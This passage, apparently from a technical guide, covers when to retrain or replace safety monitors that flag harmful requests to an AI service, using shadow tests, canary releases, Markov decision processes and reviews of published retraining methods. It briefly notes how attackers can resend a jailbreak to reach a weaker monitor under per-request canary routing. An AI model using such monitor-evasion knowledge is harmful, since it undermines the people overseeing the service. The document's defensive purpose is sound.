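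Suppose the new monitor alone is right on 36 cases and the old one alone on 24. Then *z* = 12/√60 = 1.55. Two equally accurate monitors would give a result at least this favourable to the new one about 8% of the time. Sadeghian and colleagues let a new model take over if *z* is at least 1, which an equally good model would reach about 16% of the time, so this one would pass. It would fail a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires 1.645. The result justifies continuing the trial, but it is modest evidence that the new monitor is more accurate and no evidence that it catches more harm. The same 60 cases could break down like this:

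| Cases | New monitor alone right | Old monitor alone right | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 34 | 16 | 2.55 |
| Harmful | 2 | 8 | −1.90 |
| All | 36 | 24 | 1.55 |

Here the new monitor avoids 18 false alarms but misses six more harmful requests. An operator willing to do 40 extra reviews to catch one harmful request should reject the new monitor, even though it makes fewer errors in total. Harmful cases therefore need their own test, with enough cases to give a clear result. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that, if two models disagree on 10% of cases, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy requires 376 labelled cases at the lenient threshold of *z* = 1. A one-point difference requires 3,391. To compare catch rates, all of these cases have to be harmful, and a random sample would need about 75,000 requests to include 376 harmful ones.

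The comparison also depends on how the harmful cases were found. If they all come from the old monitor's flags, the old monitor is right on every one, so the new monitor can't score higher on them. Using only the old monitor's known misses, which it got wrong by definition, biases the comparison toward the new monitor.

The operator can avoid both biases with a shadow test, in which the new monitor scores all live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. When both monitors flag a request or both pass it, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements need labels. Suppose that in one day, the new monitor flags 60 harmful requests that the weakened old monitor passes, and passes 20 that the old one flags. Each also raises 500 false alarms that the other does not. Reviewers already read the old monitor's flags, so the only additional requests to label are the 560 that the new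 monitor alone flags. On harmful requests, *z* = 40/√80 = 4.5, which is strong evidence that the new monitor catches more of them.

That evidence is weaker if many of the requests belong to the same attack, because 60 copies of one jailbreak are closer to one independent case than to 60. The comparison also can't reveal harm that both monitors miss, so the operator has to keep auditing unflagged requests.

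### Canary release in Retrain-Alert-Rollback

A shadow test doesn't show how people react to the new monitor's decisions, for example whether attackers rephrase the requests it blocks. To learn that, the operator needs a canary release, in which the new monitor makes real decisions on a small share of traffic. Sadeghian and colleagues include one in a set of rules called Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR). RAR retrains a model only if it passes three gates:

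1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the training window has labels.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points since before the drift.

If there is an alarm but the second or third gate stays closed, RAR alerts a person and keeps the old model running.

Every new model then goes through two canary stages. In the first, it handles 20% of inputs until 300 of them have labels. In the second, it handles all inputs until 600 have labels, while the old model scores them in the background. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin or does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the inputs look corrupted, or if labels take too long to arrive. A model that gets through both stages takes over only if *z* is at least 1.

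RAR pauses retraining after a rollback, for a time that depends on the cause. If the new model performed badly, the pause is brief, and RAR can end it early if the old model's accuracy collapses. If the data were corrupted, the pause is longer, but it ends early if 200 inputs in a row look clean.

The whole cycle takes 6,390 inputs at the default settings, which include a label delay of 800 inputs.

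| Step | Calculation | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Collect labelled training data | 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 | 2,690 |
| First canary stage | 800 + 300/0.2 | 2,300 |
| Second canary stage | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 6,390 |

The label delay counts three times because each step has to wait for its own labels. The total holds if the drift detector raises its alarm within the first 2,690 inputs. If another drift arrives before the cycle ends, the new model may be out of date when it replaces the old one.

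The invented service receives 6,390 requests in about an hour and a half, but RAR's accuracy rules would not work there. Even if the monitor stopped catching anything, its accuracy would fall by only 0.45 percentage points, so the third gate would never open. The check against the most common answer would make RAR roll back a healthy monitor, because a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the healthy one. Only about three of the 600 requests in the second stage would be harmful. To use RAR for a safety monitor, the operator would have to replace accuracy with separate limits on the catch rate and the false-positive rate, and set the length of each stage by the number of harmful requests it contains.

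### What the 13-stream comparison found

RAR did not always do as well as simpler rules, though Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to. They compared it with six other rules on eight real data streams and five made by adding drift or corruption to real ones. None of the streams came from a safety monitor. Each rule's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions, measured in prediction errors. Misses and false alarms counted equally.

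When one retraining was penalized as much as one error, the highest average score on each stream came from frequent retraining, either on a fixed schedule or after every drift alarm. At higher penalties, RAR beat both of these rules and never retraining on four streams, but only within a range of penalties on each stream.

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with added corruption and then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
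| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, retraining more often was better, and above them, not retraining at all was better. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the result varied between runs. A stronger alternative to RAR was to retrain only if the expected gain exceeded the cost. This rule beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when a retraining cost up to 10 errors, and on seven when the cost was 1,000.

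RAR tended to do better when its cycle fitted between one drift and the next. It beat alarm-triggered retraining on two of the three streams where the cycle clearly fitted, even at the low cost. On the four streams where it didn't fit, RAR did worse on three and showed no clear difference on the fourth. But this is a sample of only seven streams, and one of the two wins became a loss with a different type of model.

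The canary itself usually lowered the score. When each retraining counted as one error, removing the canary from RAR raised the score on 11 of 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on one. Removing it also removed rollback, which in RAR can happen only during the canary stages. Adding a canary to alarm-triggered retraining also lowered the score on 11 streams. The canary rejected many new models that would have helped, with up to 57 rollbacks per run on the forest data. It also didn't reliably prevent severe failures. The largest temporary fall in accuracy was smaller with the canary on only 6 of 13 streams.

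Rollback also did poorly in the test meant to show its value, a stream with subtle data corruption. After the corruption began, RAR rolled back in 22 of 30 runs, but it still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than alarm-triggered retraining, out of about 539,000 predictions.

RAR had two advantages that its scores don't reflect. It retrained less often before the drift the team added. On the electricity stream with abrupt drift, for example, it did so twice per run instead of 17 times. Its different pauses also helped in a test where real drift began soon after a period of corruption. RAR resumed normal operation before the drift in all 30 runs, while a version with one fixed pause was still locked in all 30. The team built that stream after an earlier test found no difference, so the result shows only that the benefit is possible.

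### Limiting harm during a release

A canary release, which first sends only part of the traffic to the new monitor, limits the harm from a broken monitor but delays the benefit of a good one. Suppose the invented service sends 20% of traffic to the new monitor for four days, and that a fault would take equally long to notice after a full release. If the old monitor catches only 60% and the new one catches 90%, the canary leads to 480 more misses than an immediate full release. If the new monitor is broken and catches nothing, the canary prevents 960 misses. The canary therefore reduces expected misses only if the chance that the new monitor is broken is above one in three. If the old monitor still catches 80%, the canary adds 160 misses when the new monitor works and prevents 1,280 when it is broken, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a broken monitor is above one in nine. Offline tests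 should make that chance much lower than one in three, so the replacement for a failing monitor needs a faster kind of release.

One option is to run both monitors during the trial and flag a request if either one flags it. In the shadow-test example, the old monitor catches 400 harmful requests a day and the new one 440, but together they catch 460. Even if the new monitor is broken, the pair catches at least as many as the better monitor would alone. Running both also produces more false alarms, 1,495 a day instead of 995, so this works only if reviewers and users can tolerate them for a few days.

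If the operator uses a canary, it should assign whole accounts to the new monitor instead of single requests. If 20% of requests are randomly assigned to the new monitor, somebody who sends the same attack ten times has an 89% chance of reaching it at least once. If the new monitor is weaker, limiting it to 20% of traffic then gives much less protection than that share suggests. Attackers can still open several accounts, but this takes more effort.

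Before releasing the new monitor, the operator should save the old one with its threshold and, for a probe, the version of the language model it was built for. If the old monitor was failing, the operator also needs a fallback to use after a rollback while preparing another replacement.

When the new monitor takes over permanently, the drift detector also needs a new reference sample and alarm threshold, because the old ones are based on the previous monitor's scores. *Regime-Conditional Verification* recalibrates its detector after every accepted repair, using traffic that includes the new kind of harm. Without this step, the detector could raise an alarm just because the monitor had changed.

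## The choice as a Markov decision process

Most rules for when to retrain compare the cost of an action with the misses it would prevent. They mostly ignore how one choice affects the next. Adapting a weakened monitor this week may avoid the need to retrain it later, but if the operator waits, a new threshold may no longer help. A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choices and takes these later effects into account. *A Stitch in Time* (Liebman, Zavesky and Stone, 2018) was the first paper to describe updating a deployed model as an MDP, in which the operator can keep, adapt or retrain the model.

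### States, actions and the Bellman equation

An MDP has five parts:

- The states are the conditions the monitor can be in, such as good, weakened or failing.
- The actions are what the operator can do in each period.
- The transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) give the chance that the monitor is in state *s′* next period if it is in state *s* now and the operator takes action *a*.
- The cost *c*(*s*, *a*) is the expected harm during the period plus the cost of the action.
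- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. A cost one period away counts γ times as much as the same cost now, and a cost two periods away counts γ² times as much.

The model is called Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the operator doesn't need to know how the monitor reached its present state. Discounting future harm can make sense even though a missed attack next year is as bad as one today. A weekly discount factor of 0.95 has the same effect as a 5% chance each week that the plan ends, for example because the company replaces the whole monitoring system. The plan then lasts 20 weeks on average.

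A policy assigns an action to every state. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected total discounted cost from state *s* onwards under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The equation reduces planning over many periods to a comparison of the current actions. For each action, the operator adds the cost this period to the discounted cost of the states it may lead to, then picks the action with the lowest total.

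### A weekly example with three states

Suppose the operator of the invented service decides once a week. A weakened monitor misses an extra 50 harmful requests a day (350 a week), and a failing one misses an extra 150 a day (1,050 a week). As before, all losses are measured in missed harmful requests.

| Condition | Extra misses per week | Drift at the end of the week | Adapting (cost 200) | Retraining (cost 1,500) |
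|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 10% chance of weakening | Stays good | Stays good |
| Weakened | 350 | 20% chance of failing | 70% chance of good, otherwise no change | Good |
| Failing | 1,050 | None | 50% chance of weakened, otherwise no change | Good |

Each week starts with an action that takes effect immediately. The service then suffers that week's misses, and the monitor may drift before the next decision. The discount factor is 0.95.

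The best policy is to keep a good monitor, adapt a weakened one and retrain a failing one. Its expected costs are 927 from the good state, 1,415 from the weakened state and 2,427 from the failing state. To check this for a weakened monitor, the operator first works out the expected cost of running a monitor in each relevant condition this week and following the policy afterwards:

- good: 0 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 927 + 0.1 × 1,415) = 927
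- weakened: 350 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 1,415 + 0.2 × 2,427) = 1,886

The three actions then compare as follows:

- keep: 1,886
- adapt: 200 + 0.7 × 927 + 0.3 × 1,886 = 1,415
- retrain: 1,500 + 927 = 2,427

Adapting costs the least, and its cost matches the value of 1,415 used in the calculation, as the Bellman equation requires. Repeating the comparison for every condition gives this table.

| Condition | Keep | Adapt | Retrain |
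|---|---|---|---|
| Good | **927** | 1,127 | 2,427 |
| Weakened | 1,886 | **1,415** | 2,427 |
| Failing | 3,356 | 2,821 | **2,427** |

An operator can find the values by value iteration. The operator sets every *V*(*s*) to zero, puts those values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new ones, and repeats. The first pass finds the best action if only one week remains, the second if two weeks remain, and so on.

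| Pass | Good | Weakened | Failing | Best action when failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 305 | 900 | Adapt |
| 2 | 29 | 446 | 1,529 | Adapt, by less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 67 | 541 | 1,567 | Retrain |
| Limit | 927 | 1,415 | 2,427 | Retrain |

The first row shows what an operator would choose by looking only one week ahead. Adapting a failing monitor counts as 200 misses and leaves an average of 700 actual misses that week, for a total of 900, which is less than the 1,500 for retraining. Retraining is better only because its benefit lasts beyond that week. The policy is right from the third pass, but the values need about 150 passes to come within one miss of their limits, which takes a computer well under a second.

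Other policies show how much each decision matters. All of these costs start from a good monitor.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adapt when weakened, retrain when failing | 927 |
| Adapt when weakened or failing, never retrain | 1,057 |
| Retrain as soon as the monitor weakens | 2,850 |
| Wait until the monitor fails, then retrain | 3,601 |
| Never act | 11,848 |

Most of the saving comes from adapting early. If adapting were impossible, the best policy would be to retrain as soon as the monitor weakened, at three times the cost. An operator who can adapt the monitor at low cost should therefore wait longer before retraining than one who can't.

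The policy is the best one for any retraining cost between about 410 and 2,460 misses, so the operator doesn't need a precise estimate of that cost. Below that range, the operator should retrain a weakened monitor too, and above it, the operator should only ever adapt.

The choice is much more sensitive to how long retraining takes. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that theoretical work on retraining costs typically ignores this delay. If retraining takes one week in the example, a failing monitor causes another 1,050 misses in the meantime. Adapting it then has a slightly lower expected cost than retraining (3,519 compared with 3,554). An operator with a slow release process should add states such as "failing, new monitor due in one week" to the model, because otherwise the resulting policy will retrain too often.

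### Threshold policies and machine replacement

In the example, the right action gets stronger as the monitor gets worse. Operations researchers know this pattern from machine replacement, in which an operator repeatedly decides whether to run a worn machine for another period or pay to renew it. *Reinforcement Learning algorithms for regret minimization in structured Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes a version with numbered states of wear and two actions, continue and maintain. To minimise the average cost, the operator should maintain the machine if and only if its wear has reached some threshold state. The model makes three assumptions about transitions:

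- Maintenance always returns the machine to its best state.
- Without maintenance, the machine never improves.
- A more worn machine is at least as likely as a less worn one to move to any given state that is worse than both.

A threshold makes planning much easier, because the operator only has to find one number instead of a separate action for every state. The same result holds for stale data. *Towards Optimal Tradeoff Between Data Freshness and Update Cost in Information-update Systems* (2022) models a server that, when it receives a request, either updates its data at a fixed cost or incurs a staleness cost that depends on the data's state. An optimal policy is to update once the state reaches a threshold.

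With more than two actions, a monotone policy takes the place of a threshold. It never switches to a weaker action as the state gets worse. *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes* (2017) gives four conditions that guarantee such a policy. Costs must rise as the state gets worse, and a worse state now must make worse states more likely next period. The usual remaining conditions are that a stronger action's advantage in immediate cost and its advantage in later states both grow as the state gets worse.

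The three-state example breaks the last condition. Adapting often returns a weakened monitor to the good state but never a failing one, so its advantage in reaching that state shrinks as the monitor gets worse. The best policy is still monotone, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But this isn't guaranteed. If adapting never helped a failing monitor and retraining counted as 20,000 misses, the best policy would be to keep a good monitor, adapt a weakened one and keep a failing one.

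An operator with several monitors may also save effort by retraining them together. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) proves that, when an operator replaces a group of machines together, each machine's wear threshold for replacement falls as the others wear. So if monitors share a labelling effort or a release, one moderately weakened monitor may not justify a joint retraining until a second has also got worse.

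### When the monitor's condition is hidden

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows whether the monitor is good, weakened or failing. In practice, the operator has only a small label audit, which gives noisy evidence of the monitor's state. A Markov decision process (MDP) in which the state is seen only through noisy evidence is called a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) explains how to turn a POMDP back into an ordinary MDP. The operator replaces the unknown state with a belief state, the probability of each condition given all the evidence so far, and chooses actions based on that.

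After action *a* and new evidence *y*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new *b*(*s′*) = P(*y* | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / P(*y*)

The sum over the previous states *s* accounts for the action and the drift that followed it. The rest of the formula is the calculation that Drift2Act uses for kinds of drift, where dividing by P(*y*) is the rescaling step.

Suppose the operator released a good monitor four weeks ago and has kept it since, without collecting any labels. Drift alone has reduced the probability that it is still good to 0.9⁴, or 66%. The operator now labels 100 requests that scored just below the threshold and finds six misses. On the earlier figures for this group, the average number of misses per 100 requests is three if the monitor is good and six if it has weakened. If misses in this group rise in proportion to total misses, the average is 12 if the monitor is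 failing.

| Condition | Belief before the audit | Chance of finding six misses | Belief after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 65.6% | 5.0% | 44% |
| Weakened | 24.7% | 16.1% | 53% |
| Failing | 9.7% | 2.5% | 3% |

A weakened monitor produces six misses on average, but an operator who sees six still can't rule out a good monitor, because the monitor was much more likely to be good than weakened before the misses were counted.

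The Bellman equation for beliefs has the same form as before, except that the operator has to average over every result the next evidence might give:

*V*(*b*) = min over *a* of [ Σ *b*(*s*) *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*y* | *b*, *a*) *V*(new *b*) ]

The first sum runs over states and the second over possible evidence *y*. This is much harder to solve because there are infinitely many beliefs. Krishnamurthy notes that exact solutions are intractable in general.

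A simple approximation is to average each action's costs from the table for known conditions, weighted by the belief. After the audit, the average cost is 1,512 for keeping, 1,334 for adapting and 2,427 for retraining, so the operator should adapt. By the same calculation, the operator should keep the monitor if the audit finds four misses or fewer, adapt it if there are five to 11, and retrain it if there are 12 or more.

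### Paying for labels as an action

In a POMDP, labelling is itself an action, with a cost and a benefit. Before the audit in the example, the best action was to adapt, with an expected cost of 1,363. If the operator first labels 100 requests and then follows the rule, the expected cost averages 1,274 over all possible results, so the labels are worth 89 misses. Labels that revealed the monitor's condition with certainty would be worth 170, the most that any audit that week could be worth. The approximation probably undervalues labels, because it assumes that the operator will learn the monitor's condition the next week without them, when they would also help with later decisions.

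The value of labels depends on the operator's belief about the monitor. An audit would rarely change the decision immediately after a release that the operator trusts. It would also be of little use if the operator were almost certain that the monitor was failing. Labels are most useful between these extremes, when different audit results would lead to different actions.

This suggests a policy of keeping the monitor when the probability of a fault is low, labeling data when it is moderate and retraining when it is high. For a similar problem in factory quality control, a policy with this structure is not always best. Girshick and Rubin claimed in 1952 that it was, but Taylor later found a counterexample. Ross (1968), in *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, then worked out the correct structure for a simpler case.

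In Ross's model, a production process is either good or bad, and the operator can't see which. In each period, a good process turns bad with probability π, and a bad one stays bad until the operator revises it. The operator can produce an item without inspecting it, produce one and inspect it to learn the process's true condition, or revise the process. These actions correspond to keeping, labelling and retraining. Ross proved that the best policy needs at most three cut-offs on *p*, the probability that the process is bad. With all three, as *p* rises, the operator first produces without inspecting, then inspects, then produces without inspecting again, and finally revises.

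Ross gave an example in which the second produce region is necessary, although it seems wrong for the operator to stop checking just as a fault becomes more likely. In the example, a bad item costs 4, an inspection costs 6 (including any loss from the item), a revision costs 10, π is 0.1 and eight periods remain. The operator should produce if *p* is below 0.404, inspect between 0.404 and 0.489, produce between 0.489 and 0.521, and revise above that.

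At *p* = 0.5, producing one more unchecked item has an expected cost of 2 and raises *p* to 0.55, at which point the operator will revise anyway. An inspection would cost more and is unlikely to change the plan enough to justify the extra cost, while revising at once would give up a period of low-cost production. The three options still have similar expected total costs, at about 19.13 for producing, 19.18 for inspecting and 19.22 for revising. Removing the second produce region would increase the cost by less than 0.4% at any *p*, so an operator loses little in this example by using the simpler three-region policy.

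Ross also found when the operator should never revise the process, however bad it seems. If *R* is the cost of a revision and *C* the loss per period in the bad state, this is the case when

*R* ≥ *C* / (1 − γ(1 − π))

The right-hand side is the total discounted loss that a revision prevents before the process goes bad again, which makes this a discounted version of the break-even rule. With *C* = 350, π = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, it comes to about 2,400 misses, so retraining at a revision cost of 1,500 misses is worthwhile for a monitor known to be weakened, if no cheaper repair exists. Ross showed that if the revision cost is below this limit and the inspection cost is high enough, the operator should never inspect. The operator then revises whenever *p* exceeds a single threshold.

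### More conditions and imperfect labels

With more than two hidden conditions, the regions can have complicated shapes. *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* (1976) shows that there are at most four regions under two assumptions about the transition matrix. The matrix must be upper-triangular, so the process never improves without a repair. It must also be "totally positive of order two", meaning that the determinant formed from any two rows and any two columns is at least zero. In effect, a process that starts in a worse state must tend to end up in a worse one. The drift in the three-state example satisfies both assumptions. The result covers repair, inspection and inaction, but not a partial repair like adapting. Mine and Kawai (1982) credit Rosenfield with showing that a monotone four-region policy is optimal for such an inspection and replacement problem.

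Both Ross and the 1976 paper assume that an inspection reveals the true condition, but a label audit gives only a count of misses. *Performance Improvement of Time-Balance Radar Schedulers Through Decision Policies (Extended Version)* (2017) uses a machine-replacement model with this kind of evidence, where the operator sees how many items are defective but not whether the process is good or bad. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* extends several of Ross's results to imperfect observations and gives conditions on observation quality under which the best policy for a two-state process is particularly simple.

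Krishnamurthy describes the general argument for a threshold on beliefs. Suppose the operator chooses between keeping and retraining, and the cost of retraining minus the cost of keeping, including all later costs, falls as the belief gets worse. Then if retraining is the better choice at one belief, it is also better at every worse belief. The operator only has to find the belief at which the choice changes, and can do this by simulating a few candidate thresholds, without solving the Bellman equation.

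All of these models need transition probabilities, and past audits can supply them. Ross derives an estimate for the two-state process. If an operator checks it *n* periods after each time it was known to be good, and finds it still good in a fraction *q* of those checks, the estimate is

π = 1 − *q*^(1/*n*)

Suppose the operator has audited monitors ten times, always four weeks after a trusted release, and found seven of them still good. The estimated weekly chance of drift is then 1 − 0.7^(1/4), or 8.5%. Ten audits give only a rough estimate, so it makes sense to test the policy with weekly chances of both 4% and 15% before relying on it. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) estimates both the transition probabilities and the costs from records of past decisions. Its example is replacing bus engines, whose condition shows only indirectly in mileage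 and test results.

### Liebman and colleagues: the model and the data as the state

Using only three conditions simplifies planning but leaves out most of what an operator knows about the monitor and its traffic. Liebman and colleagues use a much richer state, made up of the current model's parameters and the latest batch of data. Because examining a whole batch may take too long, their system examines a random 10% of it before choosing an action. Retraining fits a new model to that sample, adapting averages the old model's parameters with the new one's, and keeping leaves the current model unchanged.

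They maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost, which is the same problem with the sign reversed:

reward = (number of observations handled correctly) × (value of each) − (cost of the action)

In the experiments, each correct observation added 10 to the reward, each training sample subtracted 5, and the discount factor was 0.95. Adapting used half as many samples as retraining. If retraining used only the 10% sample, it would need to raise the success rate by five percentage points to offset the penalty for its samples within one batch. Adapting would need to raise it by 2.5 points.

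The parameters can take any value, so the system can't list every state. It lays a grid over the values near the current model and the latest data, then runs value iteration on the grid points. For a model that tracks a single average, each state pairs the average the model assumes with the true average of the data. The system assumes that the next batch's average will be normally distributed around the present one, which gives the transition probabilities. Value iteration produces cut-offs for how far the data may move from the model before the system should adapt or retrain, and the system recalculates them as new data arrive. If the rewards and transitions change smoothly from state to state, the error from using a grid shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

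Liebman and colleagues tested this on three sources of data:

- simulated points from a two-dimensional normal distribution whose mean and spread drifted at random
- the tempo and loudness of songs that users of the website This Is My Jam chose as favourites between 2011 and 2015
- more than 1.8 million customer-service chats from AT&T, collected over 214 days

In most tests, the model only had to track the distribution of the data, and an observation counted as correct if it fell close enough to the model's mean. In one test on the chats, which was closer to a monitor's task, a logistic regression used two features to predict whether a chat had solved the customer's problem.

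The experiments compared value iteration with seven other policies. Three always took the same action (keep, adapt or retrain), and a fourth chose at random. A fifth adapted if the data had moved by more than 25% from the current estimate and retrained if they had moved by more than 50%. The other two were the error-based detectors DDM and HDDM, which adapted at their warning level and retrained at their drift level. Over 30 time steps, value iteration had the highest total reward in every test, and the differences were statistically significant.

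This is evidence that counting later costs helps, but it doesn't show by how much, because the paper reports the results only as curves. The comparison also favours value iteration, since the other policies aren't given the costs and the two detectors ran with default settings. The system treats the 10% sample as the true state instead of keeping a probability distribution over possible states. That may work for the average tempo of songs, but a sample of the invented service's traffic contains very few misses.

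The size of the grid is a more practical limit. With 50 points per dimension, a model with one parameter has 2,500 pairs of model and data, but a model with two has more than six million. For a simulated problem with 20 dimensions, Liebman and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates *V* from sampled states. This version again earned the highest reward, though it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. A monitor fine-tuned from a language model has billions of parameters, so an operator would have to summarise its condition in a few numbers, such as its estimated catch rate and the time since its last retraining.

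### AMUSE: practising on simulated drift

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, so it doesn't require the transition probabilities. On a live monitor, the errors would be missed attacks and unnecessary retrainings. *AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training the policy in a simulator first. Its motivating example is a model that predicts disease, where each update requires analysts' time and a new safety evaluation.

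The operator starts with a model of how inputs relate to labels today and a model of how that relationship may drift. The simulator uses both to generate many possible futures. In each one, a policy network decides at every time step whether to update or keep the classifier. The network's inputs are the classifier's recent accuracy, precision and recall, its coefficients, its accuracy when last updated and the time since then. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trains the network to choose actions more often if they turned out better than expected. It limits the size of each change to the network so that a few lucky runs can't distort the policy.

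The reward is zero for keeping the classifier. For updating, it is

(accuracy of the new classifier) − (accuracy of the old classifier) − ρ

Both accuracies are for the current data, and ρ is a penalty that discourages updates. This reward differs from the operator's real objective, which is high accuracy in every period, minus a fixed cost μ for each update. The reward doesn't count the accuracy lost while the operator waits. Suppose accuracy falls by one point a month. Twelve monthly updates gain one point each and one yearly update gains 12, so the total gain is the same, but the yearly update incurs only one penalty. Discounting, with a factor of 0.8 in the experiments, makes the policy update sooner. Chislett and colleagues also used further simulations to choose a ρ that gave good results on the operator's real objective.

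They tested two versions over 500 time steps, with 50 simulated drift paths. The static version never changed after its initial training, while the dynamic one kept learning from the results of its decisions. In the first experiment, the simulator used the true drift process. In the second, it underestimated the size of the drift and left out sudden changes and some of the features that determined the labels. The table shows accuracy summed over all steps, minus update costs, with μ = 0.05.

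| Policy | Correct simulator | Wrong simulator |
|---|---|---|
| AMUSE, dynamic | 346.7 | 337.6 |
| AMUSE, static | 346.9 | 336.9 |
| HDDM alarm | 344.0 | 335.2 |
| DDM alarm | 341.4 | 333.5 |
| Equally spaced updates | 339.5 | 330.1 |
| Updates at random times | 331.4 | 322.5 |
| Always update | 327.2 | 318.4 |
| Never update | 263.8 | 263.8 |

The comparison with equally spaced updates is the most informative, because Chislett and colleagues matched the number of updates to AMUSE's. With the correct simulator, the difference of about seven units equals 1.5 percentage points of accuracy at every step, and it comes entirely from better timing. The advantage over the HDDM alarm is smaller. With the wrong simulator, dynamic AMUSE updated 26 times on average and HDDM 58 times. When updates carried almost no penalty (μ = 0.01), their totals were 338.7 and 337.5, with standard errors of about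 1, so AMUSE's main benefit was needing fewer updates. The gap between the dynamic and static versions of AMUSE was also within the margin of error.

Even the wrong simulator was fairly close to the test data, since both used logistic regression and random drift. All the tests used simulated data, with 10,000 labelled examples at every step. AMUSE also assumes that the process generating the drift doesn't change, an assumption the AMUSE paper calls perhaps too strong for real use.

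An operator could build a similar simulator for a safety monitor by replaying stored traffic and adding new kinds of attack at random times. The policy would learn to respond to the attacks the operator had thought of. The reward should be based on misses instead of accuracy. The simulated labels should be as few and as late as the real ones, so that the policy doesn't learn to rely on information it won't have after deployment.

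### What later work has added

Learning the policy directly from an operator's history is difficult. Regol and colleagues point out that an operator typically has no more than 10 to 20 past models and datasets, while standard reinforcement learning needs far more. They also observe that the transitions involve no randomness if the state consists of the date and the model in use. Retraining switches to today's model, and keeping leaves the old one in place. The only unknown is how well each model will perform on later data. UPF forecasts this and then compares total future costs, much as the Bellman equation does.

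Trial and error reduces retraining when an operator can simulate many episodes. *ADORN* (2026) applies Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, to models that run mobile networks. Over 300 training episodes, retrainings per episode fell from 4–6 to 1–3, compared with eight for a policy that always retrained. The prediction error settled at 17% to 18%, below the designers' limit. A safety monitor might have only a few serious drifts a year, so collecting 300 live episodes would take decades.

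*Adapting Under Fire* (2025) uses a different set of actions. Its agent maintains a network-security classifier by choosing among training it on its own labels, updating it online, buying labels for selected examples, and continual learning, which replays old examples to preserve what the classifier learned from them. As the agent gained experience, it relied less on the classifier's own labels and more on online updates and bought labels. This fits the evidence that self-labelling can preserve a monitor's mistakes. The reward left out the work of finding old examples to replay, so it probably understated the work continual learning requires.

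*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) describes an MDP whose actions change the inputs instead of the classifier. An agent picks a sequence of image corrections, such as removing noise, that brings new images closer to the training data. This partly restored accuracy on corrupted images without retraining. For a text monitor, a comparable action might be decoding or translating an input before scoring it, but a correction that made an attack look like ordinary training data could hide the attack.

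A simpler method is the contextual bandit, which learns which action gives the best immediate reward in each situation but doesn't plan further ahead. Valli V and Ji (2026) used one in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* to decide when to update a classifier that predicts flight delays. The bandit made about nine updates in each run, and the classifier's F1 score was 0.207, compared with 0.172 when it was updated on every tenth batch. Delaying the labels by up to ten batches hardly changed the bandit's behaviour.

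These results are weak evidence of how good the decisions were, because the classifier was barely better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on delayed and punctual flights, was 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. About 17.5% of flights were delayed, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of 0.30, higher than that of any policy tested.

The test of different rewards is more useful. When the reward was the change in accuracy, the bandit made 169 updates per run and reached an F1 score of 0.181. When it was the change in F1, the bandit made eight updates and reached 0.229. Most flights are punctual, so the accuracy reward mainly reflected performance on those flights and depended little on performance on delayed ones. The problem would be worse for the invented service, where harmful requests are much rarer than delayed flights.

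## Where the Markov model's assumptions fail

A Markov decision process can represent drift in a monitor's inputs. In the three-state example, it does so by giving a good monitor a 10% chance of weakening each week. But the standard solution assumes stationarity, which means that this probability, every other transition probability and all costs stay the same for as long as the plan runs. The resulting plan can therefore be poor if monitors now weaken faster, or repairs fail more often, than when the operator estimated the probabilities.

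*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) describes the general case by letting the probabilities depend on the date, so that P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) becomes P_t(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Formally, this is still an ordinary MDP with the date as part of the state, but the operator can no longer learn the probabilities from experience. A monitor may weaken many times, which would normally let the operator average the outcomes of each repair, but it is "weakened in the second week of March" of a given year only once, and nobody can go back to that week to try a different action. The best policy may also depend on the date, so a repair that is right in March may be wrong in June.

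### Where two published models hold the drift fixed

Liebman and colleagues use the variance of the current sample to predict how far the next batch's average will move. Their system recalculates with every batch, so it can adjust to faster drift after it happens. But each plan assumes that the latest variance estimate will stay the same, and it ignores any move beyond a set range. Their simulated test could not expose this weakness, because its drift was a random walk governed by one fixed rule.

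AMUSE represents the two levels with separate parameters. θ_t describes how inputs relate to labels and may change at every step, while φ determines how fast and how far θ_t can move and never changes. When Chislett and colleagues trained their policy in a wrong simulator, they tested a wrong value of φ, not one that changed during use. They suggest re-estimating φ from time to time and rerunning the simulator.

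### When the drift rate changes

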